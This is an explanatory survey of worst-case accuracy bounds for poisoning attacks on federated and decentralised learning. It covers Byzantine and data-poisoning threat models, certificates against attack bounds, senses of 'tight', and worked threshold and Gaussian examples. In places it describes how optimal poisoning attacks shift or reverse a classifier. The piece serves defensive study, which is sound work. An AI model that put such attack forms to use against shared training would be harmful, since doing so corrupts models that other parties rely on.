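# Worst-case accuracy bounds for poisoning attacks on federated and decentralised learning

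## Poisoning in shared training, and what a worst-case bound states

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party, or client, computes an update to the model from its own records, and a central server combines the updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and that Apple uses it to personalise Siri. Decentralised learning has no central server, so the parties, or nodes, exchange models directly with their neighbours in a network.

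Nobody in either arrangement inspects the training data, so a party can poison the shared model, which means deliberately spoiling it by training on false data or sending false updates that the others blend into their own work. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, but an experiment of that kind cannot show what an untested attack would do. A worst-case accuracy bound is a proved limit on how much test accuracy (the share of fresh examples that the model labels correctly) any attack of a stated kind can destroy, including attacks nobody has tested. Such proofs are rarer than paper titles suggest, because few of the many poisoning theorems described as "tight" concern accuracy.

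### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function measures how badly the model fits a set of examples, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing $\theta$ increases the loss fastest. Training repeatedly moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse the plainest federated version. In round $t$ the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to all $n$ clients. Each honest client $i$ computes the gradient $g_t^{(i)}$ of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The server feeds the $n$ gradients into an aggregation rule $F$, a function that turns many vectors into one, and takes a step of size $\gamma$:

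$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma \, F\big(g_t^{(1)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)}\big).$$

In many deployed systems, each client makes several passes over its data and uploads new parameters instead of a single gradient. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), describes this as the usual process.

$F$ is usually the mean. Suppose five clients report, for one parameter, the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so one client makes the server step in the wrong direction. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging and returns about 0.97. Much of the theory is about how far rules like the trimmed mean can limit the damage, and how much accuracy they lose when honest clients' gradients differ. Such differences can arise because the clients hold different data (heterogeneity), so an unusual gradient does not prove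 that a client is malicious.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks in Heterogeneous Decentralized Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a decentralised round in three steps. Each node first updates its own model with a gradient from its own data. It then exchanges updated models with its neighbours in the graph. Finally, it aggregates these models with its own, using either a robust rule or a weighted mean. At the end, each node has its own model, and these models may differ. A corrupted node can affect the others only through its neighbours, so the damage it can do may depend on its position in the graph.

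### Two kinds of corrupted party

In a data poisoning attack, the corrupted parties follow the training protocol but choose their training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker to know the distributions from which all honest clients draw their data, but require it to choose the false data before training begins. Label flipping is the standard example of data poisoning. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, ten nodes learn to recognise handwritten digits, and one of them computes its gradients correctly but on reversed labels, so that a picture of the digit $b$ carries the label $9-b$.

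In a Byzantine attack, the corrupted parties may send any message at any time. The name comes from distributed computing theory, where it describes components that fail in arbitrary ways. Byzantine clients can read what the honest clients send, act together, and change their behaviour partway through training. In sign flipping, a simple case, the client computes its true gradient and sends a negative multiple of it. Papers on federated learning often call Byzantine attacks "model poisoning".

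*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) treats data poisoning as a special case of the Byzantine threat, because a Byzantine client can always send exactly the messages that some false dataset would have produced. With the same number of corrupted clients, the worst Byzantine attack is therefore at least as damaging as the worst data poisoning attack. Whether it is strictly worse depends on whether one measures fit to the training data or performance on unseen data.

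### The worst case as a maximum

Write $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of permitted attacks, $\mathrm{acc}_0$ for the test accuracy without an attack and $\mathrm{acc}(a)$ for the test accuracy under attack $a$. The accuracy loss of $a$ is the difference between the two, and the worst-case accuracy loss is

$$\Delta^{*} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big[\, \mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}(a) \,\big].$$

For data poisoning, $a$ is a choice of false training data. For a Byzantine attack, $a$ is a strategy that sets each message the corrupted parties send as a function of everything they have seen so far. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of maximum for a single training run on one machine, namely the largest number of test errors the resulting model can make under any permitted change to the training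 set. Since $\mathrm{acc}_0$ does not depend on the attack, maximising errors is equivalent to maximising accuracy loss.

The maximum $\Delta^*$ is hard to compute because the set $\mathcal{A}$ is usually enormous, and evaluating a single member of it means training a model from start to finish. Researchers therefore bound $\Delta^*$ from below and above. The accuracy loss from any known attack is a lower bound on the worst case, called an attack bound. A certificate is a proved upper bound on the accuracy loss of every permitted attack, including those nobody has thought of. The optimisation by Sosnin and colleagues produces both. Every permitted change to the data that the solver tries is a real attack, so the resulting accuracy loss is an attack bound. The solver also proves certificates by solving a relaxed version of the problem that allows all the real attacks and some impossible ones.

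Suppose a model scores 92% without an attack, the best known attack reduces this to 80%, and a proof shows that no permitted attack can lower accuracy by more than 30 points. The worst-case loss $\Delta^*$ is then between 12 and 30 points. A stronger attack would raise the lower bound, and a tighter proof would reduce the upper bound. Failing to find a stronger attack does not reduce the upper bound, and the upper bound is not evidence that an attack causing a 30-point loss exists. Even without a known attack or a proof, $\Delta^*$ is at least zero if corrupted parties may behave honestly. It is also at most 92 points because accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a certificate of 92 points is correct but adds no information.

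The direction of these inequalities often causes confusion. An upper bound on accuracy loss is also a lower bound on the remaining accuracy. In the invented case, accuracy never falls below 62%. Papers on certification tend to report this lower bound as "certified accuracy". Papers on optimisation also prove lower bounds, but on error, which means that some harm is unavoidable. Converting claims about accuracy into accuracy loss before comparing them removes the ambiguity.

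### What a claim has to fix

The claim that "at most ten per cent of clients are corrupted, so accuracy drops by at most five points" is too incomplete to prove or refute.

- The number of corrupted parties, and the unit of counting. Most theorems allow $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$ and require $f < n/2$, because with half or more corrupted the error can be arbitrarily large, as Farhadkhani and colleagues note. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) has a limit per iteration, so the faulty machines can change from one round to the next. Sosnin and colleagues count altered training examples, and a single client may hold thousands of those. In the setting of Sangsiri and Tao (2026), in *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Gradient Perturbations*, there is no headcount: every client's reply may be wrong, by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$.

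- What the corrupted parties know. Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by whether they need the training data, the training process, the honest updates, the updates of fellow attackers or the defence in use. Sign flipping needs no information about other clients. Theorists usually grant the attacker everything, down to the aggregation rule and the honest clients' vectors in the current round.

- What they may send or change. The range runs from arbitrary vectors, through gradients computed on arbitrary data, to gradients computed on real data with false labels. It can be narrower still: one of the two threat models in Sosnin and colleagues lets the attacker move each feature of an example only a fixed distance. Farhadkhani and colleagues also treat a mixed case, in which some clients' data are wholly corruptible and every other client has a few bad records.

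- Whether the claim concerns one fixed training algorithm or the best possible one.

- Whether it concerns one data distribution or every distribution in some class. A certificate computed for a particular training set and test set does not carry over to next month's data.

- Whether the random seed is fixed. Sosnin and colleagues fix the initial parameters and the order in which training visits the examples, so their guarantee covers one seed. Other theorems bound an average over seeds, or hold with high probability. An attacker who has to commit before learning the seed can do no more damage on average than one who knows it.

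- The quantity, and whose model it belongs to. Accuracy is one candidate. Others are the loss, the gap between the loss reached and the lowest one possible, the distance to the best parameters and, for models whose loss surface has many valleys, merely the size of the remaining gradient. On a graph there is a further choice. Peng and colleagues bound separately how far the worst honest node strays from the average of the honest models, and the accuracies they plot in their opening example belong to that average, which no node need actually hold.

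The first three entries determine the set $\mathcal{A}$, and a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. If everything else stays the same, a certificate against strong attackers therefore also holds against weaker ones, so a ceiling proved for Byzantine clients covers data poisoning. A certificate against label flipping, however, gives no guarantee against a client that can send arbitrary messages. Attack bounds carry over from weaker attackers to stronger ones, because a Byzantine client can also do any damage that is possible with false labels alone.

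### "For this algorithm" and "for every algorithm"

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the server combines updates by the mean, or by any other weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result any vector it chooses, and so can prevent training from converging. This is because a sum with one unrestricted term can take any value, whatever the other terms are.

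A single Byzantine client can prevent convergence when the server averages the updates, but not under every aggregation rule. In the same paper, Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. They prove that training with Krum converges if $n > 2f + 2$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, and the honest gradients are accurate enough. With one Byzantine client, five clients in total satisfy the first condition. The result about averaging therefore does not show that federated learning in general is hopeless.

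Something does remain true for every algorithm, and it is much milder. Let $G^2$ bound the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, and let $\mu$ measure how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Allouah and colleagues prove, in the simplest case of their theorem, that no algorithm can guarantee a gap to the lowest possible honest loss smaller than

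$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f} \cdot G^2 .$$

With one Byzantine client among ten, the limit is $G^2/(64\mu)$. Under plain averaging, the same client can do unlimited harm. The limit in the formula is an error floor, meaning that no algorithm can get below it on the hardest problem of a stated class.

In symbols, the claim about a fixed algorithm $M$ concerns $\max_a \mathrm{error}(M, a)$, while the claim about every algorithm concerns

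$$\min_{M} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathrm{error}(M, P, a),$$

where $P$ ranges over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of learning problems. The class has to be there. For a single known problem the best algorithm would ignore the clients and print the right answer, and no attack could touch it.

The two sorts of claim also need different proofs. An attack on a fixed algorithm can exploit that algorithm's formula, but a claim about all algorithms needs an argument that does not depend on any particular one. Sangsiri and Tao give a simple argument of this kind. They take two loss functions, one with its minimum at $-R$ and the other with its minimum at $R$, neither of them anywhere steeper than $\varepsilon$. Replies may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, so the reply "the slope here is zero" is permitted at every point for both functions. If every reply is zero, an algorithm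 cannot distinguish the two functions, even with infinitely many queries. Whatever point it returns, the loss there is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon R$ above the minimum for one of them.

An error floor is a poor guide to the error of any particular deployed system. The hard problem used in the proof may involve data nothing like the system's, and the system's algorithm may do far worse than the best possible one.

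### Three senses of "tight"

A bound is tight if the bound from the other side meets it. Authors mean at least three different things by "meets".

The strictest sense requires the attack bound and the certificate to be equal. Sosnin and colleagues achieve this on a toy problem with 100 training points in the plane. When the attacker may flip fewer than six labels, their solver proves that the best attack it has found is optimal, up to numerical tolerance. The shared value is then the worst case for that dataset and seed.

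Theorists more often use "tight" to mean equal up to a constant factor. Sangsiri and Tao call their thresholds tight, and their algorithm guarantees $5\varepsilon R$, ten times the floor of $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon R$ from the argument above. For Allouah and colleagues the factor is four, since the floor has $1/(8\mu)$ where their algorithm's guarantee has $1/(2\mu)$. That factor assumes an aggregation rule with the best possible robustness coefficient, and they know of no rule that attains it exactly. The usual notation omits these constants. $O(\cdot)$ stands for a ceiling up to some constant, $\Omega(\cdot)$ for a floor up to some constant, and $\Theta(\cdot)$ for both. It helps to check which symbol a result uses. The paper by Boudou and colleagues has "tight" in its title, but for Byzantine attacks by fewer than a third of the clients their summary of results gives only an $O$, and they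 say that a strong matching floor is missing.

The loosest sense is equality in rate, where the upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with some of the quantities involved but may differ by a factor that is not constant. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call their algorithm optimal up to logarithmic factors. Farhadkhani and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds that training needs. These match except that one term of the upper bound contains the condition number $K$, a measure of how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, and the corresponding term of the lower bound does not. The bounds agree up to a constant when $K = 1$, but when $K = 100$ that term is a hundred times larger in the upper bound. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is the right one, which is reasonable but unproven.

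How much the difference matters depends on what the bound is for. A constant factor of ten is harmless when deciding whether one aggregation rule scales better than another, but in a statement about accuracy it can mean losing 50 points instead of 5. Allouah and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared their guarantee with actual training runs on a small regression task. The predicted and measured errors were similar in shape on a logarithmic scale. But once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so the guarantee carried no information in that range. Both the theorem and the comparison were in units of training loss.

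## How the test distribution turns model error into lost accuracy

Most poisoning theorems bound how far an attack can move a model's parameters or how much it can raise the loss. To convert such a bound into a bound on accuracy, we need to know how many test inputs lie where the model's predictions change. That depends on the test distribution, the distribution of inputs and labels used to measure accuracy. A model with a single parameter can show the whole conversion.

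### A threshold that two clients can move

Suppose each input is one number and the two classes are equally likely. Positive inputs are normally distributed with mean +1 and negative inputs with mean −1, both with standard deviation $s$. The model predicts "positive" for every input above a threshold $t$, and by symmetry the best threshold is 0. Ten clients each report a threshold and the server averages the reports. The eight honest clients report 0, and the two corrupted clients may report any $r_1$ and $r_2$ in $[-2, 2]$. The averaged threshold is therefore $t = (r_1 + r_2)/10$, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

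The model therefore moves by at most 0.4, whatever the test data look like. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, its accuracy is

$$A(t) = \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+t}{s}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{s}\right).$$

| Spread $s$ | Accuracy at $t=0$ | Accuracy at $t=0.4$ | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
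| 0.5 | 97.7% | 94.1% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 1.9 |

When the threshold moves by 0.4, the accuracy loss rises and then falls as the spread $s$ grows, with a peak of about 3.7 points near $s = 0.55$. When $s = 0.25$, hardly any inputs lie between 0 and 0.4. When $s = 1$, many do, but the classes overlap so much that the new threshold corrects about two old mistakes for every three it introduces. If every test input were a positive example between 0 and 0.4, the same shift would reduce accuracy from 100% to zero.

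The corrupted clients can do no better than to report 2 twice (or −2 twice). To see this, differentiate:

$$A'(t) = \frac{1}{2s}\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{1+t}{s}\right) - \varphi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal bell curve. For positive $t$, $1+t$ is farther from zero than $1-t$, and $\varphi$ falls with distance from zero, so the derivative is negative. By symmetry accuracy also falls as $t$ drops below zero. The minimum over $[-0.4, 0.4]$ is therefore at the two ends. For $s = 0.5$ the attack bound and the certificate are both 3.6 points, which makes the bound tight in the strictest sense. Without the limit on reports, the two clients could push the threshold past all the data. The model would then put every input in one class, and accuracy would approach 50%.

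This proof used the aggregation rule, the permitted reports and the exact test distribution, and real problems rarely supply the last of these. (On a graph it would also need the position of each node, since every node then has its own threshold.)

### Counting the predictions that can flip

A weaker argument works for any classifier. Let $h_0$ be the model without an attack and $h_a$ the model under attack $a$. An example costs accuracy only if $h_0$ is right about it and $h_a$ is wrong, and it wins accuracy back in the opposite case. So

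$$\mathrm{acc}_0 - \mathrm{acc}(a) = P(h_0 \text{ right}, h_a \text{ wrong}) - P(h_0 \text{ wrong}, h_a \text{ right}) \le P\big(h_0(x) \ne h_a(x)\big).$$

The worst-case accuracy loss is at most the probability of drawing a test input whose prediction some permitted attack can flip. For a linear model that predicts the sign of $w^\top x + b$, an attack that changes the parameters by $\Delta w$ and $\Delta b$ can flip the prediction for $x$ only if $|w^\top x + b| \le \|\Delta w\|\,\|x\| + |\Delta b|$. Given limits on $\|\Delta w\|$ and $|\Delta b|$, the accuracy loss is therefore at most the share of test inputs close enough to the decision boundary to satisfy this inequality at those limits.

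In the threshold example with $s = 0.5$, the ceiling is 5.6 points because 5.6% of test inputs lie between 0 and 0.4. The true loss is 3.6 points. Positive examples that the attack turns from right to wrong account for 4.6 points of the ceiling. The other 1.0 comes from negative examples that the original threshold misclassified and the new one classifies correctly. These corrections reduce the true loss, but the ceiling counts them as losses. Counting only flips of inputs that were originally classified correctly would lower the ceiling to 4.6 points.

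A bound can also overcount by adding up flips that no single attack can cause together. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied models that fit the training data almost equally well but disagree about individuals. They call the largest share of predictions that switching to any one such model can change the "discrepancy", and the share that at least one such model changes the "ambiguity". The same distinction applies to the models an attack can produce. Raising the threshold to 0.4 flips 5.6% of inputs and lowering it to −0.4 flips another 5.6%, but no attack does both. A method that checks separately whether some attack can flip each test point gives 11.3 points, about three times the true worst case.

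On real data, the gap between changed predictions and lost accuracy can be far wider. In a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a competing model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but changed the predictions for over 17% of people. The choice among competing models affected 44%. As upper bounds on accuracy loss, these figures would be 17 and 44 percentage points, while the actual difference is one. In their more extreme toy example, four linear classifiers each get 75 of 100 data points right. Any two of them disagree on 50 data points, and at least two disagree on each of the 100, yet switching between classifiers does not change accuracy.

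With two classes, flip counts also give a lower limit on the accuracy loss. An attack can correct only mistakes the clean model already makes, so the loss is at least the share of flipped predictions minus twice the clean error. (Marx and colleagues prove the same inequality as a cap on discrepancy.) For the threshold at $s=0.5$, the loss is therefore at least 1.1 points. The limit is tighter for more accurate models. If the clean model errs on 1% of inputs, the share of flips overstates the loss by at most two points.

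Finding the inputs that can flip is itself hard. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can change only training labels. They prove that finding how many changes it takes to flip one test point is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no efficient general method is known or expected. They compute lower and upper bounds on the number instead. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) solves a related problem exactly for linear regression, where the trained model has a closed formula, but describes exact solutions as impractical even for decision trees.

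### The optimal attack on Gaussian data

In the threshold example, corrupted clients choose the parameter they report. A data-poisoning attacker has less direct control, because it can influence the model only through training on false examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) solved this harder problem for one-dimensional Gaussian data and a single learner. The attacker adds false examples equal in number to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data, with inputs anywhere in $[-u, u]$ and either label. The learner predicts the sign of $wx + b$, with $w$ restricted to 1 or −1, and minimises the hinge loss $\max\{0,\, 1 - y(wx+b)\}$. This loss is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 away from it, and grows linearly for the rest.

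They prove that an optimal attack needs only the two ends of the permitted interval, each with the wrong label. For class means $\gamma_1 \le \gamma_2$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, the attack then has one of two effects. Either the boundary moves by some distance $t$ and the error becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2+2t}{2\sigma}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2-2t}{2\sigma}\right),$$

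or $w$ changes sign and the classifier reverses, so that it is now wrong exactly where it used to be right. With means of −1 and 1 and $t = 0.4$, the formula gives the error in the threshold example.

For those means, the theorem's expression for the shift simplifies to $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac12 + \epsilon)$. Suppose two of ten clients are corrupted and all hold equally much data, so that $\epsilon = 1/4$, and let $u = 2$. The boundary then moves by 0.17 for $\sigma = 0.25$, by 0.34 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and by 0.67 for $\sigma = 1$, and accuracy falls by 0.02, 2.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. The loss grows with the spread in these three cases, whereas a fixed shift of 0.4 reduced accuracy less at $\sigma = 1$ than at 0.5. The difference arises in training, because the clean loss has a flatter minimum when honest examples are more spread out, so the same number of false examples moves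 the boundary farther.

The size of the permitted set, $u$, has no effect on the shift as long as the classifier does not reverse, because the slope of the hinge loss is the same for a false example at 2 as for one at 6. But the loss itself grows with distance, so when $u$ is large enough, reversing the classifier gives a lower total hinge loss. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, the theorem's condition for a reversal holds once $u$ reaches about 6.2. The worst-case loss of accuracy is 2.5 points just below that value and about 95 points just above it.

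To extend such results from the distribution to a finite training set, Suya and colleagues have to convert a distance between models into a difference in error. They assume a constant $\rho$ such that moving the parameters by a distance $\delta$ changes the test error by at most $\rho\delta$. In the threshold example with $s = 0.5$, the smallest $\rho$ that works for every threshold is about 0.4, so a move of 0.4 could lower accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. This is cruder than counting flips. If a nonzero fraction of test inputs share a single value, no finite $\rho$ exists.

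For data of any shape they prove only a ceiling. Let $h_c$ be the classifier trained on clean data, $w_c$ its weights, $L$ its average loss on clean data, $\ell$ the loss as a function of how far a point lies on the wrong side, and $\mathrm{Size}$ the width of the permitted set measured along $w_c$. Then

$$\text{error under the optimal attack} \;\le\; L(h_c) + \epsilon \cdot \ell(\mathrm{Size}).$$

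For the Gaussian case with $\sigma = 0.5$, $u = 2$ and 3% false examples, the right-hand side is $0.20 + 0.03 \times 5 = 0.35$, a ceiling of 35% error. The exact theorem gives 2.31%, up from 2.28% without an attack. With $\epsilon = 1/4$ the ceiling is 1.45, which rules out nothing because error cannot exceed 1. The formula depends on sensible factors, since the first term is small when the classes are well separated with little spread and the second is small when the permitted set is narrow, but the bound is too loose to be of much use as a certificate.

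To test whether these factors explain what happens on real data, Suya and colleagues ran the leading attacks of the time on seven datasets, again with 3% false examples. The table gives the highest loss they found for a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss). "Separation" is the distance between the class means along $w_c$, which they divide by the spread for one measure and by the size of the permitted set for another.

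| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Accuracy loss (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (images) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
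| Enron without points near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a bad predictor. Deleting the 3% of Enron messages closest to the boundary makes the clean model nearly perfect but no more robust. The two ratios distinguish the Enron data from the digits much better, but they are less reliable within the groups. Adult has the highest value of both ratios and loses more accuracy than the two digit pairs above it in the table. The table's ratios are computed only from test points that the clean model classified correctly. When computed over all test points, they no longer track Adult's accuracy loss.

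Two follow-up experiments gave mixed results. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a series of increasingly good image networks, and accuracy loss fell as both ratios rose, with a correlation of −0.98 for each. They also filtered outliers from the Enron data, which raised its ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11, about twice the value for Dogfish. But Enron's loss fell only from 31.9 to 25.6 points, still three times that of Dogfish. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, not causation, and concede that the ratios cannot predict the size of the loss. The measured losses also come from specific attacks, so they are only lower bounds on the worst case. The digits may be inherently robust or may merely resist the attacks tried so far, and the upper bound above is too loose to show which.

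### When accuracy jumps

The sudden reversal of a classifier also appears in models that learn continuously from a stream of data. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) uses a teacher–student analysis, a method from statistical physics in which a fixed model (the teacher) supplies the true labels and another (the student) learns from them. An attacker intercepts each batch and replaces the true label $y$ with the mixture $(1-a)y + a y^*$, where $y^*$ is the label it wants the student to learn. It chooses $a$ to bring the student close to this target while incurring a penalty that grows as $C a^2$, so a low $C$ means a strong attack.

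For a linear student and very large batches, they solve the problem exactly. The student settles at a relative distance

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

from the teacher, where 0 means that it matches the teacher and 1 that it matches the target. So the model moves smoothly as the attack gets stronger. Now let the target be the reversed teacher. The student's weights are then $(1 - 2d)$ times the teacher's, and multiplying all weights by a positive number changes no prediction. Accuracy stays at 100% while $d$ is below one half and drops to zero as soon as $d$ exceeds it, which happens at $C = 1$. Going from $C = 1.1$ to $C = 0.9$ moves $d$ from 0.48 to 0.53 and costs 100 points.

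In this model, a proof that the student travels at most 45% of the way to the target would guarantee that it loses no accuracy, while a bound of 55% would give no guarantee on accuracy.

With small batches, the jump becomes a gradual decline. The student's weights fluctuate from step to step, so some predictions flip before others, and average accuracy falls along a curve that steepens as batches grow. The one-step-ahead attacks that Margiotta and colleagues analyse also become more effective as batches shrink. The average student reaches the halfway point at $C = 3$ with one example per batch and at $C = 1.2$ with ten. They also analyse a case closer to federated learning, in which the attacker controls only a fraction $\rho$ of each batch. For large batches, the halfway point moves to $C = \rho$, so an attacker with a fifth of the data needs the penalty on label changes to be five times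 smaller. This result assumes that the attacker ignores the clean examples when planning.

Experiments on real images (the digits 1 and 7, and cats against dogs) showed the same pattern for four architectures. Distance changed gradually with $C$, while accuracy collapsed once $C$ passed a critical value. However, the results for one of the four networks come from single runs, and the learner used no defence in any of the experiments.

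A penalty on each change does not define which attacks are permitted, so these results are not yet worst-case bounds. Replacing the penalty with a cap on $a$ turns the simplest result into such a bound. For large batches and a constant attack, the linear student ends up at $d = a$. If the attacker may only blend in reversed labels, the worst-case accuracy loss is zero for any cap below one half and 100 points for any cap above it.

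### Loss and accuracy come apart

Training algorithms minimise a surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss or the logistic loss, instead of the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Much of the theory of poisoning also bounds the surrogate because it is easier to work with.

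Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, show that loss and accuracy can respond differently to poisoning. Their attacker adds false examples to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. On Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, false examples equal to 5% of the training set cut average test accuracy by 26 points, and raising the share to 20% reduced it little further. Over the same range, however, the loss rose from about 908 to 998. The extra poison made the model's probabilities worse without changing many of its decisions. On a dataset of banknotes, accuracy kept falling, and the drop grew from 13 points to 29. Costa and colleagues tested eight datasets but give no general rule for predicting how a dataset will respond.

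An upper bound on logistic loss implies an upper bound on errors. A model gives the correct label of a misclassified example a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the total loss. Dividing the total loss by 0.693 therefore gives the largest possible number of errors. With about 1,380 training emails, a total loss of 908 allows up to 95% of them to be misclassified, and 998 allows 104%. Even a proof that no attack can push the loss above 998 would not rule out misclassifying every one of those emails. The simplest upper bound that Costa and colleagues prove always has this limitation. It is at least $n \ln 2$ for $n$ clean examples, the loss of a model that answers "50%" to everything, so it allows all $n$ to be misclassified.

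The opposite mismatch, a large drop in accuracy with a modest increase in loss, is just as easy to produce. If a test set consists entirely of positive examples at 0.2, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.4 raises the hinge loss from 0.8 to 1.2 and cuts accuracy from 100% to zero. Surrogate losses are also unreliable for counting flipped predictions. Marx and colleagues warn that the number of conflicting predictions can come out too high or too low if one looks at all models with a nearly optimal surrogate loss instead of those with a nearly optimal error rate.

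### Ten thousand test points are not the distribution

Researchers measure accuracy on a finite test set, not on the whole distribution, so the exact maximum that Sosnin and colleagues compute holds only for the test points they use. Drawing conclusions from it about new examples from the same source requires statistical inference.

For models fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the answer is standard. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured accuracies of $T$ such models are all within $\eta$ of the true ones if the number of test points satisfies

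$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\eta^2},$$

a formula that *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses to plan test sets. For one model, 10,000 points and 95% confidence, $\eta$ is 1.4 percentage points. For a thousand models fixed in advance it is still only 2.3.

Accuracy loss is the difference between two accuracies, and applying the same inequality to that difference gives an uncertainty of 2.7 points. This is pessimistic when few predictions change. In the threshold example with $s = 0.5$, only 5.6% of predictions change, and the usual normal approximation gives an uncertainty of about half a point.

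An attack search breaks the assumption behind all these figures, because it uses the damage each attack does on the test points to choose the next one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives an error of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance. If each model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, the error can be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and some sequences of models for two-class problems reach this rate. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the two expressions are 0.03 and 0.32, before constants. The second guarantee is empty once $k$ is as large as $n$ (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

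In practice, reusing test sets has caused less overfitting than this theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found little or no overfitting to the old ones, despite years of reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reached much the same conclusion from over a hundred Kaggle competitions. These results offer little reassurance when measuring attacks, because the people in those studies wanted models that work on new data, whereas an attack search scored on the test points selects whatever lowers accuracy on those points. A closer comparison is the deliberate attempt by Feldman and colleagues to overfit ImageNet, which gained about 3% after 5,000 queries. The effect would probably be larger in a two-class problem, since they show that many classes make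 overfitting harder and ImageNet has a thousand.

Tuning the attack on one set of examples and measuring the final version once on another takes relatively few examples and restores the 1.4-point margin of error for its accuracy. Drawing a fresh test set at every step also works, but a hundred steps at the same precision would take more than two million examples. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a method for reusing one test set many times that provably avoids overfitting to it.

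This problem affects certificates less than attack bounds. An attack tuned on the test points can look more damaging than it is, so the largest loss found on them may exceed the worst case for the distribution. Suppose instead that a proof covers every permitted attack and shows that accuracy on 10,000 randomly drawn test points never falls below 62%. The proof covers the attack that is worst for the distribution as a whole. That attack does not depend on which test points were drawn, so the ordinary margin for a single fixed model applies to it. The one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 points, so accuracy on the distribution is at least 60.8% under any permitted attack, however many there are.

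### When the test data differ from the clients' data

So far we have assumed that test inputs come from the same distribution as the honest clients' data, but in federated learning there is often no reason to expect this. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) gives each party its own data distribution and defines the test distribution separately, so it need not match any of them.

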